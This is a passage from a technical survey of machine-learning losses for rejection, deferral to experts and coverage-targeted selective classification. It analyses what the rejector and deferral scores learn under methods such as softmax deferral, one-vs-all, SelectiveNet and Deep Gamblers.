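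Ni and colleagues call a loss confidence-based when the same scores determine both the label and the rejection. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that using the same scores for both is too restrictive when the family of models does not contain the ideal classifier. They proposed training a classifier and a separate rejector together, and found consistent losses for two classes. Ni and colleagues tried to extend this approach to K classes.

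One of their losses compares the score g_y of the true class with the score of every other class. With exponential functions, and with the signs changed so that a positive r means reject, it is

Σ_{k≠y} exp(g_k − g_y) · exp(−r) + c · exp(b · r),

where b is a positive constant to be chosen in advance. For the best class scores, the expected value of the sum is

S = 2 · Σ_{j<k} √(η_j · η_k),

with one term for each pair of classes. The expected loss is then S · exp(−r) + c · exp(b · r), and its minimum is at a positive r exactly when S is greater than b · c.

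With two classes, S is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the likelier label. S falls steadily as p rises from one half to 1, so exactly one value of b puts the threshold at p = 1 − c. For c = 0.2, that value is 4, and the optimal scores are −0.12 for A and C, 0.03 for D and 0.04 for B. Each score determines p, so this loss teaches a probability, but it is the probability of the likelier label. Type C gets the same score as type A because the classifier in this optimum no longer makes type C's mistakes.

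With three classes, no single value of b puts the threshold in the right place for every input. Suppose the best label has a probability of 0.8, so that rejecting and answering are equally good at c = 0.2. If the other probabilities are 0.2 and 0, the threshold is in the right place at b = 4. If they are both 0.1, it is in the right place at b = 6.66. With b = 4, the system rejects an input with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, although the best label is wrong only 10% of the time. With b = 6.66, it answers an input with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, where the best label is wrong half the time.

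The rejector in this loss follows S, which depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other labels. Ni and colleagues start from the requirement that only the top label probability may matter, and derive a necessary condition for any loss that is smooth and convex in r. When the classifier is at its optimum, the slope of the expected loss at r = 0 must be zero for every set of label probabilities whose largest member is 1 − c. There is only one such set with two classes, apart from swapping the labels, but there are infinitely many with more classes. The pairwise losses do not satisfy the condition for all of them, whether they use exponential or logistic functions.

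They tested a logistic version on artificial data with eight classes and 10,000 training examples per class. One setting of the constant should make the system accept too much, and the other should make it reject too much. At c = 0.2, the first setting rejected nothing, while cross-entropy, whose loss came closest to the theoretical optimum, rejected 28.3% of inputs. The second setting rejected 46.4% at c = 0.05, against 33.9% for cross-entropy, and 28.8% at c = 0.4, against 17.3%. But at c = 0.2 it rejected 23.2%, less than cross-entropy, so the predicted excess did not appear at every value of c. On a small real dataset about yeast proteins, the separate rejectors rejected every test case even at c = 0.4.

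Ni and colleagues left open whether any consistent loss with a separate rejector exists for more than two classes. Mao and colleagues gave three examples. They consider losses that multiply a classification loss ℓ by a decreasing function of r and add a penalty for rejecting. For the exponential case, they prove that the lowest expected value of ℓ at x must depend only on the top label probability. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition, since its lowest expected value is 0.50 for label probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, but 0.64 for 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

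A loss that passes is the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the softmax probability of the true class. Its expected value approaches its lowest level when the classifier puts nearly all the probability on the likeliest label, and that level is 1 − max_k η_k, the ideal classifier's error. The other two are a margin loss that never exceeds 1 and a hinge loss whose class scores must sum to zero. In the simplest version of each, the optimal rejector score is

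r = ½ · log((1 − max_k η_k) / c).

This is the same formula as in the exponential column of the table, but with the ideal classifier's error in place of the fixed classifier's. The scores for A, B and D are therefore unchanged, while the score for C drops from 0.78 to −0.69. With the mean absolute error, the classifier's softmax outputs approach 0 and 1 however ambiguous the input is, and the ambiguity can be recovered only from the rejector.

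Before the classifier reaches its optimum, the best r depends on the classifier's current expected loss ℓ. Suppose the classifier still assigns probability 0.95 to the wrong label on type C. Its expected absolute error is then 0.905 and the best rejector score is about 0.75, so the system should reject. This score should fall as the classifier improves, so in joint training the rejector responds to the classifier's faults only until training removes them.

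Even during training, the rejector follows the surrogate loss, which can differ from the chance of error. If the classifier gives the two labels on type B their true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, its expected absolute error is 0.48, but its chance of being wrong is 0.40. At c = 0.45, the rejector minimizes the surrogate loss by rejecting, although the system should answer because its chance of error is below c. For a fixed classifier, Mao and colleagues therefore stress that the first term must count actual mistakes with 1[h(x) ≠ y], as in the loss at the start of this derivation, rather than use a smooth substitute.

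The theory behind the three joint losses is stronger than the case for using them in practice. Mao and colleagues warn that the mean absolute error is hard to optimise, that the margin loss is not convex, and that the constraint on the hinge loss is incompatible with the usual softmax output. The guarantee for the mean absolute error also weakens as the number of classes grows. With 100 classes, the excess surrogate loss must fall to 0.00000001 before the bound guarantees an excess target loss of at most 0.02. For the margin loss, 0.0001 is enough. Mao's later thesis presents the same three losses with the same warnings.

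Two-stage training avoids these difficulties. It first trains the classifier with cross-entropy, then holds it fixed and trains the rejector on the classifier's mistakes, with a logistic or exponential φ. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on three image datasets, two-stage training consistently gave a lower rejection loss than the leading methods that score rejection as an extra class, while training the classifier and rejector jointly only matched those methods.

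## What does the deferral score measure in learning to defer?

With the usual losses for learning to defer, the network's deferral score minus its highest class score serves as the rejector, so there is no separate one. The meaning of each score depends on the loss.

### Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss

Averaged over labels and expert answers at x, the loss −log p_y − 1[m = y] · log p_defer becomes

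−Σ_k η_k(x) · log p_k(x) − α(x) · log p_defer(x).

The weights on the logarithms add up to 1 + α. Dividing by this total turns the expression into ordinary cross-entropy with K + 1 outcomes, which is lowest when the output probabilities equal the rescaled weights. The minimum that Mozannar and Sontag derive is therefore

p_k = η_k / (1 + α) and p_defer = α / (1 + α).

The defer probability depends only on the expert's accuracy, rising from 0 for an expert who is never right to one half for an expert who is always right. The ideal classifier's chance of being right is max_k η_k, which can be recovered from the class outputs by dividing each p_k by 1 − p_defer. The raw deferral score can't be interpreted by itself, because adding the same constant to all K + 1 scores leaves the softmax unchanged. Subtracting the top class score from it gives log(α / max_k η_k), which is positive exactly when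 the expert is more accurate than the ideal classifier.

| Type | Expert accuracy | Probability of the likelier label | Output for that label | Defer output | Score difference | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.474 | −0.05 | no |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.29 | yes |
| C | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.528 | 0.444 | −0.17 | no |
| D | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.452 | 0.355 | −0.24 | no |

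Type A has the highest defer output, yet the system answers it. Types B and C have the same defer output, but the system sends B to the expert and answers C. Any threshold on the defer output that sends B to the expert also sends A and C, so the defer output can't serve as a rejector without the class outputs.

Verma and Nalisnick give an extreme case in which the expert is always right and two classes are equally likely. The loss is then minimized exactly by outputs of 1/4 for each class and 1/2 for deferring. These outputs lead to the correct decision, though a defer output close to 1 might seem more natural when the expert is perfect and the classifier is guessing. Verma and Nalisnick suggest that in practice training may find solutions with a defer output closer to 1, which make good decisions without minimizing the loss.

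Two common changes to the loss also change what the score means. In one, Mozannar and Sontag multiply the class term by a weight w on examples the expert got right. A w below 1 shifts the classifier's training toward the expert's mistakes. The defer output at the minimum becomes α / (1 + wα), and the class outputs shrink for labels on which the expert does well. On type D, if the expert is right 55% of the time whichever label is true and w = 0.5, the defer output is 0.43 and the likelier label's output is 0.40, so the system defers to an expert who is less accurate than the classifier. Verma and Nalisnick point out that the loss is consistent only at w = 1, although Mozannar and Sontag got better results by tuning w.

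The other change is a fee f for consulting the expert. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss weights the logarithm for each option by the difference between the highest cost of any option on that example and the option's own cost. On average, the weight for class k is η_k + f(1 − α) and the weight for deferring is α(1 − f). With f = 0.1 on type B, the defer output falls from 0.444 to 0.409. The decision is still right, but the usual formula for the expert's accuracy, p_defer / (1 − p_defer), now gives 0.69 instead of 0.80 because the defer output depends on both the accuracy and the fee.

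### How well trained networks estimate the expert's accuracy

Even without a fee, converting the defer output into an accuracy magnifies errors, because the ratio p_defer / (1 − p_defer) changes about four times as fast as p_defer when p_defer is near one half. On type A, a trained output of 0.52 instead of the exact 0.474 would give an estimated expert accuracy of 1.08.

In Verma and Nalisnick's CIFAR-10 simulation, the expert was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The correct defer output for the better classes is 0.43, so the network overshot by at least 0.07 wherever the ratio used to estimate the expert's accuracy exceeded 1. Capping these estimates at 1 makes them valid, but they are still at least 0.25 too high because the expert is never more than 75% accurate. After capping, the calibration error (the average gap between estimated and observed accuracy)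 was 7.58%, compared with 3.01% for the loss Verma and Nalisnick propose instead.

They also tested the defer output itself as an estimate of the expert's accuracy, this time with an expert who was always right on seven classes and guessed on three. The calibration error was 37.15%, against 3.32% for the ratio. Most of the 37.15% comes from the formula. Even after perfect training, the output on the seven classes would be 0.5 when the true accuracy is 1, which alone produces an error of about 35%.

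Standard recalibration methods fit a simple correction on held-out data. Verma and Nalisnick know of no general way to apply one here, because the estimate has the wrong range and every score affects every other through the softmax.

### One-vs-all: a separate question about the expert

Verma and Nalisnick's alternative applies the one-versus-all idea to all K + 1 scores. With the logistic loss as φ, the loss on one example is

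φ(g_y) + Σ_{k≠y} φ(−g_k) + 1[m = y] · φ(g_defer) + 1[m ≠ y] · φ(−g_defer).

The last two terms are the ordinary logistic regression loss for predicting whether the expert was right. At the minimum, 1 / (1 + exp(−g_defer)) equals α, and the same function of g_k equals η_k. The estimate of α always lies between 0 and 1, and the raw deferral score can now be interpreted on its own as the log-odds that the expert is right.

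The calibration gain also appeared on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven categories. The simulated expert was a second network that saw the patient's age, gender and other details, and was right 74% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick measured how far the distribution of the expert's estimated risks would have to shift to match the distribution of the true ones. This distance was 8.0 for one-vs-all and 26.7 for the softmax loss. Both experiments used simulated experts, so neither tests whether the estimates remain calibrated for human experts.

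The drawback is that a trained network's class estimates need not add up to 1, as with the one-versus-all losses for rejection. Verma and Nalisnick use only the largest estimate. The network could give two classes a probability above one half on the same input, which would distort the comparison with the expert.

### Symmetry or softmax?

Cao and colleagues asked whether the softmax was to blame for the impossible probabilities. They considered all losses of the form

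ℓ(g, y) + 1[m = y] · ℓ(g, defer),

where ℓ is a consistent classification loss over K + 1 options. If ℓ is symmetric, meaning that it treats all the options alike, they prove that any formula recovering η and α from the scores must be unbounded. Cutting off the high values is the only way to bound it. A symmetric loss lets any option's share approach 1, but a valid defer share stops at one half.

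A one-vs-all loss can have the same fault. The usual one-vs-all loss counts every option other than the true one as a "no". If it replaces ℓ, the term for the true label pushes the deferral score down on every example, including those the expert got right. At the minimum, the sigmoid of g_defer is then α / (1 + α), the same as with the softmax. Verma and Nalisnick's version avoids this by counting deferring as a "no" only when the expert was wrong.

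Cao and colleagues then built a softmax that treats deferring differently. The class probabilities are an ordinary softmax over the K classes alone. The defer probability is

exp(g_defer) / (exp(g_defer) + Σ_{k≠top} exp(g_k)),

where "top" is the class with the highest score. Leaving that class out of the sum keeps the ordering intact, so the defer probability exceeds the top class probability exactly when g_defer exceeds the top class score. The loss adds cross-entropy for the label to logistic loss for whether the expert was right, and its minimum gives η and α directly.

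They compared four losses, capping invalid estimates at 1. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the simulated expert in the results below was right 75% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. For ImageNet-16H and HateSpeech, they generated the expert's predictions from records of real people's answers. All figures are percentages.

| Loss | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 | Calibration error, ImageNet-16H | Calibration error, HateSpeech | System error, CIFAR-100 | Coverage, CIFAR-100 |
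|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric softmax | 18.7 | 22.9 | 4.0 | 24.1 | 60.3 |
| Symmetric one-vs-all | 7.5 | 11.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 | 69.1 |
| Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all | 6.1 | 11.6 | 1.7 | 22.8 | 79.8 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 5.6 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 92.6 |

The asymmetric softmax has the lowest calibration error in each column, so a softmax can work. But symmetry only partly explains the results. Replacing the symmetric softmax with a symmetric one-vs-all loss removes most of the error, even though the theorem applies to both. Removing the symmetry from one-vs-all then changes little on ImageNet-16H and HateSpeech. Symmetry explains why impossible estimates can occur, but how often they occur and how large they are seems to depend at least as much on how the loss couples the scores.

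The coverage column gives a reason not to read deferral as a sign of unreliability. Models trained with the two softmax losses had system errors within two percentage points of each other, yet one deferred about 40% of the images and the other 7%.

### The same decision, a different ranking

All of these losses put the rejector's zero point in the same place, but away from zero they give different values for the deferral score minus the top class score. For the symmetric softmax, this difference is the logarithm of α / max_k η_k. For Verma and Nalisnick's loss and the asymmetric softmax, it is the expert's log-odds of being right minus the ideal classifier's.

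| Type | Accuracy gained by deferring | Score difference, symmetric softmax | Score difference, one-vs-all or asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| C | −0.15 | −0.17 | −1.56 |
| D | −0.15 | −0.24 | −0.65 |

Suppose the expert must take half of the inputs, and the system defers those with the largest score difference. Under every loss, the system defers type B first. With the symmetric softmax, it then defers type A, for an average loss of 0.1625 with the ideal classifier. With the other two, it defers type D instead, because log-odds magnify differences near certainty, including A's small disadvantage. The average loss is then 0.1875.

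All three losses provide enough information to make the right choice, so the problem is how the scores are used. The fix is to convert the scores into the probabilities α and max_k η_k, then take their difference.

### Several experts in one softmax

With J experts, the system must also choose whom to ask. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extend the softmax loss by giving each expert a defer output and adding one logarithm for every expert who was right. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, obtain it as one member of a larger family, in which any suitable classification loss can replace the logarithm. The weights on the logarithms now add up to 1 + Σ_j α_j, so the minimum is

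p_k = η_k / (1 + Σ_j α_j) and p_defer,j = α_j / (1 + Σ_j α_j).

Each expert's output therefore depends on the other experts' accuracy. If we again add a second expert who is right 75% of the time, the first expert's output on type D drops from 0.355 to 0.239, although nothing about that expert has changed. The second expert's output is 0.326 and the likelier label's is 0.304, so the system correctly defers to the second expert.

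Adding redundant experts has the same effect. Ten identical copies of type A's expert would lower each defer output to 0.090 and the likelier label's output to 0.095. The label's output is still correctly the higher one, but the gap shrinks from 0.026 to 0.005. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trace the underfitting of classifiers trained with many experts to this narrowing.

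An expert's estimated accuracy is its output divided by 1 minus the sum of all the defer outputs. Verma and colleagues point out that this estimate has no upper limit and that an error in one expert's output spreads to the other experts' estimates. For example, if training put the second expert's output on type D at 0.376, which is 0.05 too high, and lowered the class outputs by the same total, the first expert's estimated accuracy would rise from 0.55 to 0.62. The one-vs-all version gives each expert a separate sigmoid, so errors cannot spread this way, though Verma and colleagues report trade-offs between the two losses in practice.

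Liu and colleagues try to keep the shared softmax and avoid the growing sum. Their loss rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert on each example. They prove that it is consistent and recovers both class probabilities and expert accuracies. Montreuil and colleagues dispute the claim about recovery. They argue that each expert's target is the probability of being the highest-scoring correct expert, which changes as the scores change.

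If the two experts' errors on type D are independent and Liu and colleagues' loss uses cross-entropy, the second expert has the higher score at the minimum. It is rewarded whenever it is right, so the outputs do reveal its accuracy of 0.75. The first expert is rewarded only when it is right and the second is wrong, which happens 14% of the time, so its output represents 0.14 rather than its true accuracy of 0.55. The objection therefore holds for every expert except the best one at each input. The loss also has a local minimum in which the first expert ranks higher. The system then answers type D itself, with an error of 0.30, although deferring to the second expert would give an error of 0.25.

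### Two constructions that get the decision wrong

A natural alternative would be to treat the classifier and the experts as a mixture. Hemmer and co-authors proposed this in 2022. The network assigns weights w_0 to the classifier and w_j to each expert, and the loss is the negative logarithm of

w_0 · q_y(x) + Σ_j w_j · 1[m_j = y],

where q_y is the classifier's probability for the true label. The largest weight decides who answers. Verma and colleagues prove that this loss is inconsistent, and type D again provides an example. Suppose the only expert is right 75% of the time whichever label is true. The loss is lowest with a weight of 0.56 on the classifier and 0.44 on the expert, so the classifier answers even though it is right only 70% of the time. The weights measure how much each member adds to the mixture's probability of the true label, which isn't the same as who is more accurate.

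In their paper on advice, Montreuil and colleagues found a similar failure when a system must choose both an expert and what extra information to acquire for that expert. Multiplying a loss for the first choice by a loss for the second can lead the system to choose the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The first expert is the better choice because the system can leave the information out. With exponential losses, the product loss assigns 0.60 to the first expert and 0.40 to the second, so minimizing it selects the second. An expert's score therefore depends partly on the penalty for an option that the system would never use.

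### Finding the best option without learning how good it is

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) rewrite the deferral loss and replace its indicators with smooth functions. If the replacement is the mean absolute error, the result simplifies to the several-expert form of the linear loss described earlier, which is 1 minus the total probability on the true class and on all the experts who were right. The best output again puts all the probability on the most accurate option, however accurate that is. On type D with two experts, the second expert's output approaches 1, while the outputs for the first expert and both classes approach 0. One therefore cannot tell from the scores whom to ask if the second expert is away. The scores also don't suit the method of Verma and colleagues for consulting several experts at once, because that method uses estimates of each expert's accuracy.

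The linear loss barely distinguishes between two options that are almost equally accurate. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues on photographs of house numbers, each of two experts was always right on a different 30% of the classes. Their system reached 96.1% accuracy while answering 27% of the inputs itself. Systems trained with two earlier losses reached 95.9% and 95.8% while answering 65% and 79% themselves. When a classifier is nearly perfect on these images, deferring them to an expert who is always right on their class barely changes accuracy, so systems with very different deferral rates can be almost equally accurate.

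### Separate outputs for separate quantities

Montreuil and colleagues abandon the shared scale in their paper on several experts. Their "decoupled" loss uses a softmax p over the classes and one sigmoid u_j for each expert:

−log p_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [ 1[m_j = y] · log u_j + 1[m_j ≠ y] · log(1 − u_j) ].

The expected loss splits into one cross-entropy for the label and one for each expert's success. Each part has a single minimum, at p = η and u_j = α_j. The constant λ sets how much weight the experts get in training and does not move the minimum. On type D, the outputs are 0.70 and 0.30 for the classes and 0.55 and 0.75 for the experts. Adding a third expert would leave all four unchanged. The system compares the largest class probability with the largest expert probability.

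The expected loss exceeds its minimum by a weighted sum of the separate estimation errors, each measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one distribution is from another. An expected loss near its minimum therefore guarantees good estimates of η and of every α_j, as well as good decisions. For the linear loss, a value near the minimum guarantees only good decisions.

The decoupled loss learns something close to what a much older method learns. Mozannar and Sontag describe this "confidence" method, which trains a classifier, trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers to the expert when the second model is more confident than the classifier. They accept that the method is consistent but reject it because the classifier cannot adapt to the expert's strengths, which matters when the family of models is too limited to contain the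 ideal classifier. With unrestricted functions, the decoupled loss and the confidence method have the same solution.

### If the classifier is wrong and stays wrong

The softmax, one-vs-all and decoupled losses train the deferral score on whether the expert was right, and have no term for whether the classifier's own label was right. This doesn't matter at the joint minimum, because the largest class probability there equals the classifier's true chance of being right. Type C shows what happens before training reaches that minimum.

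Suppose the class scores are stuck, with a probability of 0.95 on the wrong label, and only the deferral score can change. For the softmax loss, the slope of the expected loss with respect to that score is (1 + α) · p_defer − α, which is zero at p_defer = α / (1 + α), whatever the class scores are. The expert is right 80% of the time, so p_defer settles at 0.444. The wrong label keeps 0.528, so the system answers instead of deferring, even though it is wrong on this input 95% of the time. The other losses in this group fail in the same way, because the system compares a correct estimate of the expert's accuracy with a false confidence of 0.95.

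The linear loss does better here, although its output contains no probability. With the class scores fixed, it moves all the weight to deferring whenever α exceeds Σ_k η_k · q_k, where q_k is the classifier's probability for class k. This sum is the chance that a label drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities is correct. On type C it is 0.095, far below α = 0.80, so the system defers. If the classifier's probabilities on the other three types equal the true ones, the sums are 0.905 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.58 for D, and all four decisions match the best rule for the fixed classifier.

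The match is partly coincidence. If the expert were right 60% of the time on type D, the case would go to the expert, even though the classifier's top label is right 70% of the time. The defer output also responds to type C only while the classifier gets it wrong. Once the class scores are free to change, the linear loss moves them to the right label, and the optimal defer output on type C falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

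## What does a coverage target teach a selection head?

The losses so far penalize declining, either by a fixed amount or according to the expert's errors. A coverage target instead sets a quota, such as answering 80% of inputs with as few errors as possible. A quota suits a bank that knows how many loan applications its staff can review but can't say how many reviews are worth one bad loan. SelectiveNet, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, builds the quota into the training loss.

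### SelectiveNet's three heads

SelectiveNet is a single network with a shared body and three outputs, called heads. The prediction head gives the class probabilities. The selection head gives a number g(x) between 0 and 1, and the system answers if g(x) is above 0.5. The auxiliary head also predicts the class but is used only in training.

Let t be the target coverage, ℓ_i the prediction head's cross-entropy on example i, and ḡ the average of g over the training examples. The selective loss is

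Σ_i g(x_i) · ℓ_i / Σ_i g(x_i) + 32 · max(0, t − ḡ)².

The first term is the selective risk R, with cross-entropy in place of errors. The second is zero if average acceptance reaches the target and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall. Without this penalty, the network could lower its risk by accepting only the easiest example. The full training loss averages this selective loss with the auxiliary head's ordinary cross-entropy.

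Nothing in the loss specifies a correct value of g(x) for any example. Differentiating it shows what the selection head responds to instead. While coverage is below the target, raising g(x_i) lowers the selective loss whenever

ℓ_i < R + 64 · ḡ · (t − ḡ).

The right-hand side is the same for every example, so it acts as a cut-off. Training pushes g(x) up for examples whose loss is below the cut-off and down for the rest.

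The value g(x_i) also multiplies the prediction head's loss on x_i, so the prediction head learns little from examples that the selection head rejects. This is why Geifman and El-Yaniv added the auxiliary head. They argue that without it, the network would focus on part of the training set before its shared layers had learned useful features, and would tend to overfit to the wrong part. The auxiliary loss weights every example equally, so the shared layers keep learning from all of them.

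The auxiliary head may not fully solve the problem. Suppose the target is 50% in the four-type example, and the prediction head starts out wrong on type C. The selection head then accepts A and D, with an error of 0.175. A classifier that got type C right could answer A and C with an error of only 0.05, but the prediction head receives almost no correction on type C because g is close to 0 there. Rejecting type C is the right choice only because the rejections keep the classifier from improving on it.

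Geifman and El-Yaniv saw something similar when they plotted the internal features of a network trained with a 70% coverage target. The features of rejected images from different classes were mixed together, while an ordinary network kept the classes fairly well separated. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that SelectiveNet doesn't use capacity to distinguish between images it will reject anyway.

### Coverage misses and CIFAR-10 results

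SelectiveNet's coverage missed its target by an average of 3.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10. It answered 77.3% of the test images when the target was 70%, and 91.0% when the target was 95%. Softmax response, which uses the classifier's largest class probability as its confidence, missed by an average of 12.0 points when Geifman and El-Yaniv set its threshold using the training images.

Geifman and El-Yaniv fix this by replacing the 0.5 threshold after training. They compute g on a separate set of images and set the threshold so that the desired share of images scores above it, which requires no labels. By their bound, 5,000 images are enough to bring coverage within about two percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

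With thresholds set this way, SelectiveNet's error at 80% coverage was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for softmax response, or about 69 mistakes versus 84 on the 8,000 test images answered. At 70% coverage, the errors were 0.32% and 0.42%. However, softmax response used a separate network trained to classify every image, with no coverage target. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether SelectiveNet had lower error because its selection head ranks images better or because its classifier makes fewer mistakes.

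### One bit per input

Franc and colleagues prove that, for a fixed classifier, the best rule under a coverage target has the same form as Chow's rule. It accepts inputs whose conditional risk is below a cut-off and rejects those above it. Among inputs exactly at the cut-off, it accepts as many as it needs to meet the target, choosing at random if necessary. If a rule instead accepted some inputs with a risk of 0.40 and rejected an equally common group with a risk of 0.30, swapping the two groups would lower the selective risk without changing coverage, so the rule could not be optimal.

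The cut-off is the lowest risk level at which accepting every input at or below it meets the coverage target. It therefore depends on how common each type of input is, unlike the threshold in Chow's rule, which is set by a fixed rejection penalty.

The table gives the optimal value of the selection function for the fixed classifier. In the last column, type A makes up half of all inputs, and the other three types make up a sixth each.

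| Type | Fixed classifier's error | 50% coverage, equal shares | 55% coverage, equal shares | 50% coverage, A is half of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 50% coverage, A and D both get the value 1, although the classifier errs on D six times as often. When A becomes more common, it fills the quota alone and D drops from 1 to 0, even though D's images and labels and the classifier's 0.30 error on them haven't changed. The one fractional value, 0.2 for type B at 55% coverage, is the share of type B needed to fill the quota. It would be 0.8 at 70% coverage, so it isn't a risk estimate either.

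At the optimum, a selection head gives one bit about each input that indicates whether its risk is above or below the cut-off. That bit alone doesn't show where the cut-off is, which could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.40 in the first case and from 0.05 to 0.30 in the last.

SelectiveNet departs from this optimum in two ways. The smaller is that it penalizes a coverage shortfall but doesn't strictly forbid it. With a 50% coverage target and 0-1 loss in place of cross-entropy, the loss above is lowest when D's value is 0.98, because the slightly lower risk outweighs the penalty for falling slightly short of the target.

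The larger one is the use of cross-entropy, which also penalises overconfidence. Suppose the classifier gives type B its true probabilities but puts 0.99 on the likelier label for type D. Its expected cross-entropy is then 0.67 on B and 1.39 on D, so the selection head should learn to accept B before D, even though the classifier is wrong more often on B. Accepting B instead of D raises the error at 50% coverage from 0.175 to 0.225.

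A trained head's output also carries more information than a binary accept/reject decision. Geifman and El-Yaniv took networks trained for one coverage and moved the threshold to reach another. A network trained for 70% coverage had an error of 2.65% at 90% coverage, barely worse than the 2.43% of a network trained for 90%. If its head had only split the images into accepted and rejected, the extra 20% would have been a random draw from the rejected images. The error at 90% coverage would then have been about 5.1%, assuming the network's error over all images was 6.79%, as for an ordinary network. The head must therefore have ranked the rejected images fairly well, although the optimum doesn't require it to. A sigmoid output that changes gradually from easy to hard images would produce such a ranking.

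### From a cut-off to a ranking

A score that works at every coverage must be a proper uncertainty score, which ranks inputs by the classifier's conditional risk. For the fixed classifier, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 for A, D, B and C are proper. The optimal selection function at 50% coverage is not a proper score, even with its sign reversed, because it gives A and D the same value.

One way to learn such a score is to aim for low risk at all coverages at once. Franc and colleagues start from the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over every possible coverage. Computing it requires sorting the examples, which makes it hard to optimise. Their substitute, the SELE loss, compares examples in pairs. A mistake on example i counts once for every example j whose uncertainty score is at least as high, so it adds most to the loss when the score ranks example i among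 the safest. If no two scores are equal, the area lies between this loss and twice this loss.

For training they replace the yes-or-no comparison with log(1 + exp(s(x_j) − s(x_i))), and they prove that the minimiser is a proper score. It actually determines more than the order. For two inputs with error probabilities e_1 and e_2, the relevant part of the expected loss is

e_1 · log(1 + exp(s_2 − s_1)) + e_2 · log(1 + exp(s_1 − s_2)),

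which is lowest when s_1 − s_2 = log(e_1/e_2). Setting every score to log e plus a constant achieves this for all pairs at once. In the example, D, B and C should score 1.79, 2.08 and 2.94 above A. One could recover all four error probabilities from these scores after measuring just one of them. A single coverage target requires only a cut, while this average over all coverages yields the classifier's risk up to a common factor.

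Softmax response needs no extra training. Franc and colleagues note that 1 minus the largest class probability is a proper uncertainty score if the classifier's probabilities are exact, but this isn't guaranteed otherwise. For example, if the classifier assigned probability 0.95 to the wrong label for type C, the system would answer types A and C at 50% coverage, and its error would be 0.50 instead of 0.175.

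### Abstaining as an extra class

Two other methods add an abstention output to the classes and set the coverage afterwards with a threshold, so one trained network serves every coverage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a horse race. The network divides its money among the classes and a reserve. Money on the true class pays o times the stake, money on other classes is lost, and the reserve keeps its value. The loss is the negative logarithm of the money left at the end, which up to a constant is

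−log(p_y + p_abstain / o).

The best gambler provably never keeps a reserve if o is larger than the number of classes, and keeps everything in reserve if o is below 1, so the useful values of o lie between 1 and the number of classes.

With two classes, let p be the probability of the likelier label. If o is between 1 and 2, the optimal reserve is

o(1 − p) / (o − 1),

or 1 if this formula gives more than 1. Below that ceiling the abstention output is proportional to 1 − p, the ideal classifier's error. With o = 1.8, it is 0.11 for A and C, 0.68 for D and 0.90 for B. With o = 1.25, it is 0.25 for A and C but 1 for both B and D, so a low payoff erases the difference between doubtful inputs.

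With more classes, the output no longer depends only on the best label's chance of being wrong. At o = 2.2, the payoff that worked best on CIFAR-10, the optimal reserve is 0.73 for label probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but zero for 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The best label is wrong 40% of the time in both cases, but in the second only two labels can win. Since each pays 2.2 times the stake, a gambler can bet on both and never needs a reserve. A high abstention output therefore means that the doubt is spread over too many labels to bet on profitably.

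Like the linear deferral loss, the gambler's loss responds to a faulty classifier until training corrects the classifier. If 95% of the money bet on type C stays on the wrong label and only the size of the reserve can change, the best reserve at o = 1.8 is 1. If the bets can change too, the best reserve falls to 0.11.

On CIFAR-10, training on this loss with payoffs below 6.3 often led the network to abstain on everything, so Liu, Wang and colleagues first trained it with ordinary cross-entropy for 100 passes through the data. They wrote that the learned rejection score is not the core of the method, since one can compute the optimal score from the class probabilities without training. They credit the results to better internal features.

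Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, object that earlier methods gave the abstention output no explicit signal about which examples to abstain on. Their loss on one example is

−t_y · log p_y − (1 − t_y) · log p_abstain,

where t_y is a running average of the probability that the network has given to that example's label. It starts at 1, and each update keeps 99% of the old value and adds 1% of the current probability. After 300 passes the starting value has a weight of only about 5%. If the network keeps giving an example's label a low probability, the loss shifts towards abstaining on it.

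If the running averages are fixed and no longer depend on the starting label, the optimal abstention output is 1 − Σ_k η_k · t_k, the probability that a label drawn at random from the network's past predictions is wrong. If those predictions match the true probabilities, this is 0.095 for type A, 0.42 for D and 0.48 for B. For type C, it is 0.905 if the network has kept 0.95 on the wrong label. Unlike the gambler's loss, this loss therefore contains a record of the network's own errors. But a network that memorises its training labels gives each of them a probability near 1, which leaves almost no errors to train the abstention output on. The running averages also change during training, so the loss has no fixed minimum.

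On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, Huang and colleagues report an error of 0.67% for their method, about the same as Deep Gamblers (0.66%) and lower than SelectiveNet (0.86%). But when answering every image, their method (6.05%) and Deep Gamblers (6.12%) also had lower error than the ordinary network used for the softmax response results (6.79%). As with SelectiveNet, some of the gain could therefore come from the classifier.

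### Discarding the trained head

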